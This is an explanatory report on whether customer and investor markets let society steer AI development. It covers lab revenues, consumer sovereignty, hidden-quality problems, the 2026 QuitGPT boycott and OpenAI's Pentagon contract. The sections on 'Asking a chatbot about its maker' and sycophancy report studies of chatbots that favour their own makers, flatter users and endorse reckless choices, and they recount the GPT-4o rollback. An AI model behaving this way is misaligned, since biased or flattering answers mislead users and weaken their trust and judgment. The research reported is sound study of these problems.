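# Whether markets let society steer the development of AI

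## What it would mean for markets to steer AI

Private companies build the most capable AI systems with money from customers and investors, which may give the public some influence over the technology. People can stop paying a company if they dislike what it does or buy more if they approve, and a company that loses enough customers and investors will eventually have to change course or close. It is harder to say whether this pressure amounts to society steering the development of AI, since it can push a company in a direction that none of the people who paid intended.

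This report covers general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable of these systems.

Labs get money from consumers, from businesses and governments as customers, and from investors. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and spent $18.8 billion on computing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). The research firm Sacra attributes 74% of Anthropic's revenue over the preceding year to some 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000, and the rest to about 40 million smaller ones. OpenAI's run rate, which is its recent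 revenue scaled up to a year, was $50 billion at the end of November, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Investors supply even more. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for $81 billion, the largest such offering on record, and seven technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion. After fees, the two sales were to bring the company roughly three times what its customers had paid it since January.

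### Influence, steering and society

Steering here means changing what labs build, how fast they build it and what precautions they take, in a direction intended by those exerting the influence. With sums this large at stake, markets very likely have some influence on AI, but even a large influence isn't steering unless it moves labs in the intended direction.

Suppose a bank buys Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, because its software team is late with a project. The bank has no view on how fast AI should advance, but its payment adds to revenue that Anthropic plans to reinvest in research, talent and computing, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). To serve such customers, Anthropic must book much of its computing capacity years ahead, before it knows how much they will use, as The Indian Express'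 *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains. By 10 November its purchase commitments and leases stood at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) estimates that recouping spending on this scale would take hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue. The most likely way to earn that much is to train more capable models that can do more of their customers' work, so the bank's purchase helps, in a very small way, to speed up AI.

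No customer in this chain asked for speed, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called in September 2026 for slower improvement in AI capabilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as ruling out a slowdown unless the rest of the industry joins. That position is understandable, since Anthropic's customers could move to a faster rival, and every other lab can reason the same way. Anthropic's managers did choose to sign the contracts, and The Indian Express also reports that the company delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Demand therefore does not settle every decision, but no buyer chose the pace of the industry as a whole.

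On other matters, buyers seem to get what they intend. Many businesses wanted models that write good code, and Anthropic's early focus on coding drew a steady stream of business customers, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). If labs keep improving their models at programming because programmers pay for it, then a market is steering AI in the full sense of the word, at least in what labs build.

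Even if markets did steer AI, it would not follow that society was steering it. Suppose large employers pay well for AI agents that can replace junior staff, and labs build them as a result. The market would have steered AI as its buyers intended, but the junior staff would have had no part in the decision, because they had nothing to buy or refuse. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, describe a gap of this kind as a "democratic deficit". AI companies decide every day what their systems optimise for, whose data they use and which risks they accept. Hadfield and Freedman regard these as choices about values, and think only a government can make them on the public's behalf. A defender of markets can reply that the companies do not decide alone, because millions of customers decide with them.

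### Consumer sovereignty

That reply has a long history in economics, where it is called consumer sovereignty. William Harold Hutt, who popularized the term but was not sure he had coined it, defined it in *Economists and the Public* (1936). He wrote that the consumer is sovereign when, as a citizen, he has not handed over to political institutions the power that "he can exercise socially through his power to demand (or refrain from demanding)". Under this definition, consumers exercise their power as much by refusing to buy as by buying. The definition also treats the market and the state as alternative holders of a single power, so citizens no longer exercise as customers whatever part of it they delegate to government.

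Economists have since used the phrase for two ideas. One is that consumers are the best judges of their own welfare. The other, which is the one that matters for AI, is that buyers' demand decides what an economy makes, not producers' wishes. A person could accept that adults know best which chatbot suits them and still doubt that their subscriptions determine what a lab researches. Hutt stretched the second idea rather far by counting a producer who gives up income for more satisfying work as a consumer of that satisfaction. By that definition, a lab whose owners gave up revenue to test a model for longer would be "consuming" caution, and it is hard to see how any producer could ever override consumers. The claim is testable only if the buyers and the lab are different people.

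Consumer sovereignty has advantages over voting that its critics sometimes underrate. Voters choose between bundles of policies every few years, whereas a subscriber can reconsider every month and a business that pays per use can reconsider with every task. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) notes that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and could cut or cancel their spending at any time. Buyers also do not need a majority. If a few hundred hospitals want a model that declines to guess at a diagnosis, a company can make money by selling them one, and everyone else can ignore it, even though the same hospitals would lose any vote on how all models should behave.

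Markets can also punish a seller quickly, without an official having to find it at fault. OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2, had a lacklustre debut in the autumn of 2026. Hindustan Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the company's run rate then stayed roughly flat for two months and ended November nearly 20% below its internal outlook. OpenAI had also recently cut the size of its latest funding round and lowered its target valuation. As far as one can tell, customers were reacting to a disappointing product, and there is not yet evidence that they would react as fast to a reckless research programme.

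Speed matters here because governments are slow, and they often lack the relevant knowledge. Hadfield and Freedman grant that development cycles run to weeks and months and that much of the technical knowledge sits inside the companies. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) go further and argue that market mechanisms have the advantage of providing their own incentives and enforcement. They propose governing AI through means such as insurance and audits, but even they do not claim that market forces alone would protect society's interests.

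### Exit, voice and prices

Customers and investors who are unhappy with a company have two basic responses, which the economist Albert Hirschman named in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving, as when a customer cancels or a shareholder sells. Voice means staying and trying to change things by complaining, organising or voting. Exit takes little effort and needs nobody's permission, but it gives the company little information. When a subscriber cancels ChatGPT, OpenAI has to guess whether the reason was the price, a better rival or an objection to the company's conduct. Voice supplies the reason, but it takes more time and effort and usually works only if the company has some cause to listen. Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice, because the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and the company then loses its best-informed critics.

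Investors' voice depends largely on control rights, meaning the legal power to appoint directors or decide company policy. A share can carry control rights or a claim on profits without the other. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes one class of shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, that generally has no votes, and a single founders' share that has 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders but no claim on profits.

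Most people who affect a market never complain to anyone and influence one another mainly through prices. A price signal is the information about wants, scarcity or risk that a market price conveys to people who act on it. When computing capacity runs short, for example, its price rises, and customers use less of it without needing to know why. An externality is a cost or benefit of a transaction that falls on people outside it. If a criminal uses a lab's model to break into a clinic's records, the patients bear a cost of a sale they had no part in. Unless something such as a lawsuit makes the lab or its customer pay that cost, the model's price will not reflect the harm.

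### The argument in four premises

These ideas make it possible to state the claim that society steers AI through markets as an argument:

1. Preference: buyers and investors care about the direction of AI, and they act on that concern when they spend and invest.
2. Transmission: their money changes what labs decide, in the direction they intend.
3. Completeness: the prices on which buyers, investors and labs act carry the costs to everyone affected.
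4. Representation: enough people share in this influence, and evenly enough, for the result to count as society's.

If all four premises hold, society steers AI through markets. Preference and transmission alone would show only that buyers and investors steer it; completeness and representation are needed to extend that conclusion to society. Each premise can also hold for some decisions and fail for others. For example, buyers may well determine how good models become at programming but have no say over how long a lab tests a model before release. Even if a premise fails, governments would not necessarily steer AI any better.

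What people do would be stronger evidence against the preference premise than what they say. In a Quinnipiac survey of more than 1,500 American adults, cited by Hadfield and Freedman, nearly 70% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. The premise would be false if people with such views still chose AI products by price, quality and convenience, as everyone else does, even when they knew that one lab took more care than another. The same goes for investors who say they worry about AI's risks but trade on expected returns alone.

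The transmission premise would be false if customers left or investors sold and labs carried on with the same research, at the same pace and with the same precautions. A lab might have enough cash to wait out the loss, or find other backers. The premise would also be false if labs responded by doing the opposite of what those customers or investors wanted. For example, a lab that lost customers over its safety record could try to win them back with a more capable model, and release it sooner than planned.

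A formula that Tomei and colleagues use for the value of an AI investment helps to show what completeness demands:

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

Here RAV is the risk-adjusted value of the project to the investor, E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the standard deviation of the return (how widely it may vary), and λ is the investor's aversion to risk. Take a project with an expected return of $10 billion, a standard deviation of $4 billion and a λ of 0.5. Its risk-adjusted value is $8 billion. Suppose the project is also certain to do $3 billion of damage to outsiders. The investor's figure is still $8 billion, because E(X) covers only private returns unless someone deliberately adds externalities. If the investor had to pay for the damage, the figure would drop to $5 billion. A single large cost that no lab, buyer or investor has to take into account would be enough to refute completeness, though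 a trivial nuisance missing from prices would not.

Representation is the hardest of the four to define, because nobody has settled how widely influence must be spread before a result counts as society's. A "dollar vote" gives more weight to people who spend more, while a ballot counts each person once. This inequality does not refute the premise by itself, because it would make no difference if large and small spenders wanted the same things from AI. A reasonable test is whether labs would have built something else, or built it at another pace, if everyone affected had carried equal weight. If so, the premise is false. The people affected include many who are not current customers. Bengio and colleagues put weekly users of the leading AI systems at 700 million or more, and estimate that fewer than one in ten people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

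## What buyers reward when they choose an AI product

Boycotts aside, most people who pay for AI want help with something like an essay or a spreadsheet, and they choose whatever product seems to do the job. They aren't trying to direct AI's development. The preference premise could still hold if their choices rewarded everything they care about, including caution and honesty. That depends on how much buyers can tell about the products.

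### What a lab can learn from a sale

Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot buys its accuracy, speed and tone together with the company's privacy terms, testing practices and plans for the next model. The payment shows only that the whole bundle was worth at least $20 to that person. If sales rise after the company releases a model that is faster and was tested for longer, it cannot tell from the sales figures which change customers liked.

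Labs get more detailed information by giving different versions to different users and by asking people to rate answers. They can also train models on these ratings. One common method, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the answer that a person preferred more likely relative to the other. A user's taste can therefore affect the model even if the user pays nothing. However, people can only rate what they see, and they cannot judge from ordinary answers, such as travel advice, how carefully a lab checked a model for dangerous uses.

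George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) uses second-hand cars to explain what happens to a market when buyers can't judge quality. To apply this to AI, suppose that half of all labs test their models carefully, and that a fully informed buyer would pay $30 a month for a careful lab's model and $10 for a careless one's. A buyer who can't tell them apart will offer about $20. If careful testing brings a lab's costs to $24 per subscriber, careful labs lose money until they cut back on testing or leave the market. Buyers then expect carelessness and offer $10, even though a buyer and a careful lab would both have gained from a sale at $27.

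A buyer finds out that a car is bad when it breaks down, but buyers cannot judge some qualities even after use, such as whether a repair was really necessary. Michael Darby and Edi Karni (1973) called these credence qualities. Much of a model's safety falls into this category, because a company may use a model for a year without learning whether it would have helped a stranger make a weapon.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists the conditions a market must meet to reward safety. Companies and consumers need accurate information about how safe a product is, and consumers must prefer safer products and act on that preference. Askell and her co-authors, who were all at OpenAI at the time, doubted that buyers of AI, including companies and public institutions, would have this information. They compared advanced AI to aviation software,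 which consumers cannot evaluate either. The comparison slightly understates the problem with AI, because regulators inspect aviation software on passengers' behalf.

### Paying for a privacy label

If hidden quality is the obstacle, a trustworthy label should help. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tested this for privacy in an online experiment with 610 participants. Each participant could use a personalised AI shopping assistant, which raised their earnings immediately but might leak their data to a pricing algorithm that would then make them a worse offer in a later round of bargaining. In a comparison group, a lottery imposed the same loss without any leak, so a difference between the groups would reflect dislike of the leak itself. Some participants knew the chance of a loss was 30%, while others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%.

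When participants knew the odds, about half of them used the assistant, whether or not their data was at risk. When the odds were vague, they were significantly less likely to use it if they faced a possible data leak than if they faced the lottery. AI users usually face vague odds, since they rarely know how likely a company is to lose their data. A lab with excellent security may therefore lose wary customers just as a lab with poor security does, and it has no easy way to win them back.

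The experimenters then offered a label that would guarantee no leak in a second round. Participants named the most they would pay, and they got the label if a randomly drawn price was no higher than their bid. Nobody gained by understating what the label was worth to them, because the bid did not set the price. On average, participants bid more than the theoretical optimum. This is surprising because Erlei and colleagues also cite field experiments in which many shoppers refused to pay even a modest premium for privacy.

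The experiment is good evidence that some buyers would pay for a quality they cannot see if someone credible revealed it, even though the stakes were small (50 of the experiment's coins were worth a dollar) and the label was perfect by design. Real labels are less dependable, and researchers have found discrepancies between Apple's privacy labels and what companies do with data. People might also bid far less for a label about risks to strangers, because privacy mostly protects the buyer.

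### Asking a chatbot about its maker

Buyers who want to judge a lab's conduct can read the news, and many now ask a chatbot about it. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether chatbots are fair to their makers' competitors. They took 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies, used 25 prompt templates to ask 21 of those companies' models about them, and scored how favourable each answer was. They found strong evidence that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treat controversies about their own makers more gently than those about other companies, but no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google.

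Finke and Casper measured the size of the effect on a scale where 0 means equal treatment and 1 means that a model is always favourable to its maker and never to anyone else. xAI scored 0.15, which is larger than it may sound because no usable model could come near 1. In one example, a user gave Claude Opus 4.7 a blog post about a customer who had waited more than a month for Anthropic to sort out a billing problem, and the model's advice included keeping the subscription. In another, GPT-5.5 advised against boycotting OpenAI or materially reducing use of its products. Finke and Casper chose these answers because they were unusually favourable, so they are not typical.

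It is unclear whether the companies intended this behaviour or it arose by accident in training. Either way, users are unlikely to notice it, since detecting it took a large statistical comparison. People have other sources of news, and a bias of this size probably changes few purchases at present. But some buyers get their information about a lab's failings from a product the lab sells.

### The buyer who is about to leave

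Even when buyers can see and value a quality, a seller may neglect it, as the economist Michael Spence showed in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975). A seller that charges everyone the same price has to set it low enough to keep the marginal buyer, who is almost indifferent between buying and not buying. If the seller improves the product, it can raise the price only by what the improvement is worth to that buyer. Other customers may value the improvement much more, but the seller cannot collect the difference.

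Suppose a chatbot has ten subscribers, five committed and five casual, who all pay the same monthly price. The lab can leave the chatbot unchanged, test it for longer (which only the committed subscribers value) or make it faster (which only the casual subscribers value).

| | No change | Longer testing | Faster answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to each committed user | $25 | $29 | $25 |
| Value to each casual user | $20 | $20 | $22 |
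| Highest price that keeps all ten | $20 | $20 | $22 |
| Cost of the change | $0 | $10 | $15 |
| Lab's revenue minus cost | $200 | $190 | $205 |
| Value to all users minus cost | $225 | $235 | $220 |

The lab earns most by making the chatbot faster, which is the worst of the three options for users and the lab combined. Longer testing would create the most value, but the lab would lose $10 on it because the casual users would not pay more. Dropping the casual users and charging the committed ones $29 would not help either, because it would bring in only $145 before the cost of testing.

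Spence's general result is similar. For a given number of subscriptions, the seller raises quality until the cost of a further small improvement equals the number of subscriptions times what that improvement is worth to the marginal buyer, the one only just willing to subscribe. To create the most value, the seller would have to use what the improvement is worth to the average buyer instead. The two rules give the same quality only if the marginal and average buyers value the improvement equally.

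The error can go in either direction. If the people closest to cancelling were also the most worried about safety, a lab would test for longer than its average customer wanted. Spence also assumed a single seller with the power to set its price, whereas frontier labs compete and sell several versions at different prices. A lab can offer a faster version to casual users and stricter privacy to companies, so Spence's result applies less strongly to speed and privacy. Caution in training is much harder to vary between versions, because they may all come from the same model.

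### Do users want flattery?

Users can see a chatbot's tone in every answer, unlike its safety testing, so their response to tone gives some idea of what they reward when a quality is visible. Much of the research concerns sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users, flatter them and approve of what they do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

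Participants who got the approving chatbot became more convinced that they were in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the earlier preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), participants also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. Labs that train on such reactions, or track which users return, have a reason to make their models flatter people.

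The comparison gave flattery an advantage, however, because the alternative was an anti-sycophantic chatbot, as Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) note in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. Many people would avoid a chatbot instructed to find fault with them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used a fairer comparison in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They had 500 people talk to three unlabelled chatbots, one agreeable, one neutral and one challenging, and then choose which to continue with. People chose the agreeable one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. But more than four in ten chose one of the others, which is a large group for a competing lab to serve.

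Conlon and Schwardmann asked whether people want more flattery than they already get. Their 1,510 participants each made ten decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Before some decisions, they talked to a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT. Before others, they talked to one with an added instruction to help them feel confident in the choice they were leaning toward. On average, 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported the participant's initial leaning, compared with 77% for the more flattering one.

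After each conversation, participants said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later task, knowing there was a small chance their choice would count. They asked for the more flattering chatbot again 1.5 percentage points less often than the ordinary one, from an overall rate of 65%, and rated it slightly less useful and enjoyable. The difference in choices is small and only marginally significant, but it doesn't support the idea that users always want more flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of flattery people like best. They also tested 54 other models and found no clear rise in sycophancy since 2024.

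These results are compatible. People can like agreement up to a point, and labs may have found roughly where that point is. The topics also differed, and someone describing a quarrel with a sister probably wants approval more than someone estimating a tax bill does. If labs have found the level users prefer, then consumer sovereignty works fairly well for tone, because users get the amount of approval they like, even though it is much more than other people would give them.

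Users may also get flattery without meaning to ask for it, because picking the better of two answers rewards any compliments in it along with its accuracy. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated AI answers two years earlier. The researchers had since trained models on those ratings, and in blind conversations participants preferred these models to a generic one. The training had also made the models more sycophantic, more long-winded and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user.

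None of these studies had people spend their own money on a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues asked what participants would pay for a weekly subscription, but the bids were hypothetical. The studies therefore show which answers people prefer, but don't establish that flattery sells subscriptions. Flattery may also matter less than ability. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o by 5.6 percentage points, nearly four times the effect of extra flattery.

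### The GPT-4o case

OpenAI has had to decide how far to go in giving users the approval they like. In late April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon posted examples of the model praising bad ideas and endorsing reckless decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It wrote afterward that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Users who tried the update before release had seemed to like it, and OpenAI launched it even though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

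In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. Lai studied about 1,500 posts from the protest and found that some people depended on the model for practical purposes and others felt they had lost a friend, according to *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026). OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days and later made GPT-5's tone warmer. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. By OpenAI's count, only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, but with hundreds of millions of users, that could be hundreds of thousands of people.

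Users did steer OpenAI here, within narrow limits. In April 2025 public complaints overrode what the ratings had favoured and corrected a mistake the company had made by following users' choices too closely. In August paying customers kept an old model on sale for about six months and got a friendlier new one. The protesters could credibly threaten to cancel over this one feature, which made them the marginal buyers to whom a seller responds in Spence's model. By February there were too few of them to matter much commercially. There is little sign that either episode changed how fast OpenAI developed new models or how it tested them for severe risks.

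Complaints are also a poor guide to whether customers will leave. Rahimzadeh and colleagues classified Reddit posts about AI models and found that the share of OpenAI posts that were negative rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025. ChatGPT grew enormously over the same period and had 900 million weekly users by February 2026. Reddit users are hardly representative, but evidently a company can become much less popular with its keenest users without losing business overall.

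It is harder to say whether restoring GPT-4o was good for the people who wanted it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concern about sycophancy in about 9% of the ChatGPT discussions it examined, but also accounts from people who found the model's support therapeutic. A chatbot that flatters can still be useful. The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment made participants more accurate on questions with right answers and tended to pull their decisions away from their first leaning.

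The evidence on personal advice is less encouraging. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study with 1,364 people, some of whom regularly discussed personal matters with a chatbot. Those who used a sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with other people. The study did not test attachment to GPT-4o.

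Flattery is partly a hidden quality too. In the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, participants described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. They could see the tone of the answers, but many apparently missed the bias in the advice. This weakens the consumer sovereignty argument that adults may choose a comforting adviser if they want one, because many apparently don't know what they are choosing.

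### Business customers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from individuals, but businesses provide much of the labs' revenue. A bank can try several models on its own documents, demand security audits and write penalties into a contract. If a coding agent breaks the payroll system, the bank will notice and can move to a competitor. Companies can therefore judge reliability much more easily than someone asking for advice about a quarrel can, and they have good reason to pay for it.

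Some evidence suggests that labs gain from serving professional users well. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that the positive share of Reddit posts about Anthropic rose from about 20% to 35% between late 2023 and late 2025, while the negative share fell from 49% to 27%. They link this partly to Claude Code and to how well the model suited the product. Reddit posts don't measure sales, but the pattern is consistent with professional users rewarding a tool that works.

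The objection seems right about reliability and the security of the customer's own data, but weaker about harm to third parties. A bank can measure how often a model misreads a loan application, but its tests will not show whether a criminal could use the same model to attack a hospital. Although the bank may negotiate stricter handling of its data than other customers get, it will usually run the same underlying model as they do, with whatever testing the lab chose to do before release.

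## Boycotts and the 2026 campaign against ChatGPT

Some customers give up a product they like because they object to the company that sells it. In a boycott, they do this together and make a public demand, so the company doesn't have to guess why they left, as it would with an ordinary cancellation. In early 2026 many people quit ChatGPT, first over political donations by OpenAI's president and then over the company's contract with the Pentagon. OpenAI agreed to the contract on a Friday and announced changes to it the following Monday. The campaign is probably the best evidence so far for the preference premise, which holds that buyers act on their concerns about AI.

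### Lost sales and bad publicity

*The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) distinguishes two ways a boycott can hurt a company. Market disruption makes it harder for the company to get or use money and other resources, most obviously by reducing its sales. Mediated disruption works through third parties such as newspapers, whose coverage damages the company's reputation. Each can worsen the other, because a falling share price attracts coverage, which may push the price down further.

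King studied 133 American boycotts that began between 1990 and 2005. Earlier research by him and others suggests that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession. In 2001, for example, Toyota withdrew an advertisement that Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition considered racist, and announced plans to spend more with minority-owned businesses. That rate probably overstates the chances of a typical boycott, since King included only those that had already appeared in a national newspaper. Many concessions are also much smaller than a change in what a company makes.

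Boycotts seem to work mainly through publicity. The typical boycott has little effect on sales, King says in *Do Boycotts Work?* (2017), from Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research, partly because shoppers stick to their habits and partly because the protesters may never have been customers. Danye Wang examined card payments and shop visits for more than 500 firms and found that consumer-led campaigns rarely succeed, according to the Tippie College of Business's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave*. She also found that shareholders, suppliers and regulators may have much more power over a company.

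Press coverage can also give a false impression of what shoppers are doing. When the head of the food company Goya praised Donald Trump in 2020, more than 1,500 news stories had Goya in the headline, but only 18 mentioned that Trump's supporters were buying its products in response, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company’s Bottom Line?*.

Share prices fell by half a percent on average after a boycott was announced, and by a further 0.7% for each day of national coverage, according to Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). King (2008) found in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott attracted heavy coverage, especially if their reputation had recently declined. Other companies try to repair their image without conceding, by publicising good works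 unrelated to the boycotters' complaint, as McDonnell and King (2013) describe in *Keeping Up Appearances*.

OpenAI differed from the companies in these studies in two ways. Its shares were not publicly traded in early 2026, so its managers had no falling share price to worry about. It also sold subscriptions, which stay cancelled until the customer signs up again. Habit may therefore favour the boycott once people have left, whereas people boycotting a supermarket have to resist shopping there every week.

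### When other buyers take their place

Even if people do stop buying, other customers may buy more, which economists often call leakage. Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi (2024), in *Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers*, call it dampening and show how it works in a competitive market. A buyer who gives up a product lowers its price very slightly, which leads others to buy a little more. The effect on the price shrinks as the market grows, but the number of people responding to it grows at the same rate, so leakage doesn't disappear in a large market.

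For each unit that one person gives up, total output falls by:

S′ / (S′ − D′)

Here S′ is how much supply rises when the price goes up by a dollar, and D′ is the change in other people's demand, which is negative. Suppose a one-dollar increase raises supply by three units and reduces other people's demand by one. The formula gives 3 / (3 + 1), or three quarters. If someone gives up four units, output falls by three and other people consume one more.

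Leakage is therefore small when producers can easily make more or less at the same cost, and complete when supply is fixed. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) applies the second case to pollution permits, arguing that under a binding cap, one consumer's restraint has no effect on total pollution because someone else will use the permit.

Chatbots have features of both cases. Copying software costs almost nothing, and a lab with spare computing power has no reason to cut its price because a few subscribers leave, so leakage should be low. But every answer uses computing power, and a lab can't quickly get more when chips are scarce. It could loosen usage limits so that other users take up the computing power freed by departing subscribers, or use that power to train its next model. Over several years, the lab can build fewer data centres if it expects less demand, so leakage should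 shrink again.

A boycott can still cost a company money when leakage is complete. Suppose a lab has enough computing power for 100 subscribers, who each pay $20. If ten leave and the lab has to lower its price to $18 to replace them, people use the chatbot as much as before, but revenue falls from $2,000 to $1,800. This matters for the ChatGPT campaign because it aimed to hurt one company, not particularly to reduce the use of AI.

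Kaufmann and colleagues also consider two products that are equally useful but do different amounts of harm. If everyone buys one or the other, the market can settle at a single price for both. A conscientious buyer who picks the cleaner product then raises its price a little, which leads someone else to buy the dirtier one. Something like this could happen with chatbots if new customers overloaded Claude and its existing users moved to ChatGPT. The comparison is loose, because the two products differ and their makers don't adjust subscription prices from day to day.

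Leakage seems to deter few people. In a survey of 2,000 American consumers by Kaufmann and colleagues, 54% thought that a change in their own consumption would change the total by the same amount, while 38% expected a smaller effect. The researchers advise consumers who care about their impact to act on that concern, because leakage reduces the effect of their choices but doesn't eliminate it.

### From donations to the Pentagon

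The campaign, called QuitGPT, began over political donations. In September 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Trump, according to Everything-PR (2026). In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst.org, the organisers said the donations sparked their campaign. OpenAI says its employees' political giving is personal.

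QuitGPT argued on its website that ChatGPT was a fragile target because OpenAI was losing market share and spending far more than it earned. The organisers hoped that making an example of it would deter other chief executives from working with Trump and his immigration authorities. By mid-February they claimed 700,000 pledges to cancel, but Tom's Guide noted that nobody had independently verified the number (*700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT*, 2026).

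The dispute that made the campaign famous began with Anthropic, which already supplied the Pentagon but refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded access for "all lawful purposes" and threatened to end the contract and label Anthropic a national security risk. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the terms, Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out the company's technology within six months, and Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that his company had made a deal with the Pentagon.

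Calls to "Cancel ChatGPT" spread across Reddit and X, along with guides to moving to Claude. The next day, Saturday 28 February, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before, according to data from the research firm Sensor Tower that Lee (2026) presents in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. Uninstalls nearly quadrupled, but Sensor Tower did not disclose how many there were on Friday. If one user in 10,000 had removed the app that day, about four in 10,000 would have done so on Saturday.

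Sensor Tower's other figures suggest a real but smaller loss. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but they were only 2% lower than a week earlier, so part of the drop may have been a normal weekend dip. Visits to the ChatGPT website on Sunday were down 17% from the previous week.

Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on Friday and a further 51% on Saturday, when it reached first place in Apple's American App Store. On Monday 2 March it overtook ChatGPT in total US downloads for the first time. But Claude had been gaining before the dispute. It had entered the App Store's top ten in mid-February, after Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT. Downloads are also a better measure of new interest than of audience size, and ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

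Protesters gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters on 3 March. By then QuitGPT was claiming more than 2.5 million participants, including people who had cancelled, pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott on social media, according to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026). Even if all of them had quit, they would have been about 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store* (2026) reported that ChatGPT soon regained first place, with Claude second.

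### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, includes the original terms and the additions of 2 March. The original contract let the department use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but that wording could still allow the government to analyse location records or browsing histories bought from data brokers.

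The new language bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and explicitly covers personal data the government has bought. The department also said that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

OpenAI kept the contract, and the update added nothing on autonomous weapons. The original clause forbids the models from independently directing such weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The surveillance terms cover "deliberate" tracking and apply "consistent with applicable laws", so their strength depends a good deal on how the department or a court reads those words. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's explanations that week raised further questions about its willingness to do the government's bidding.

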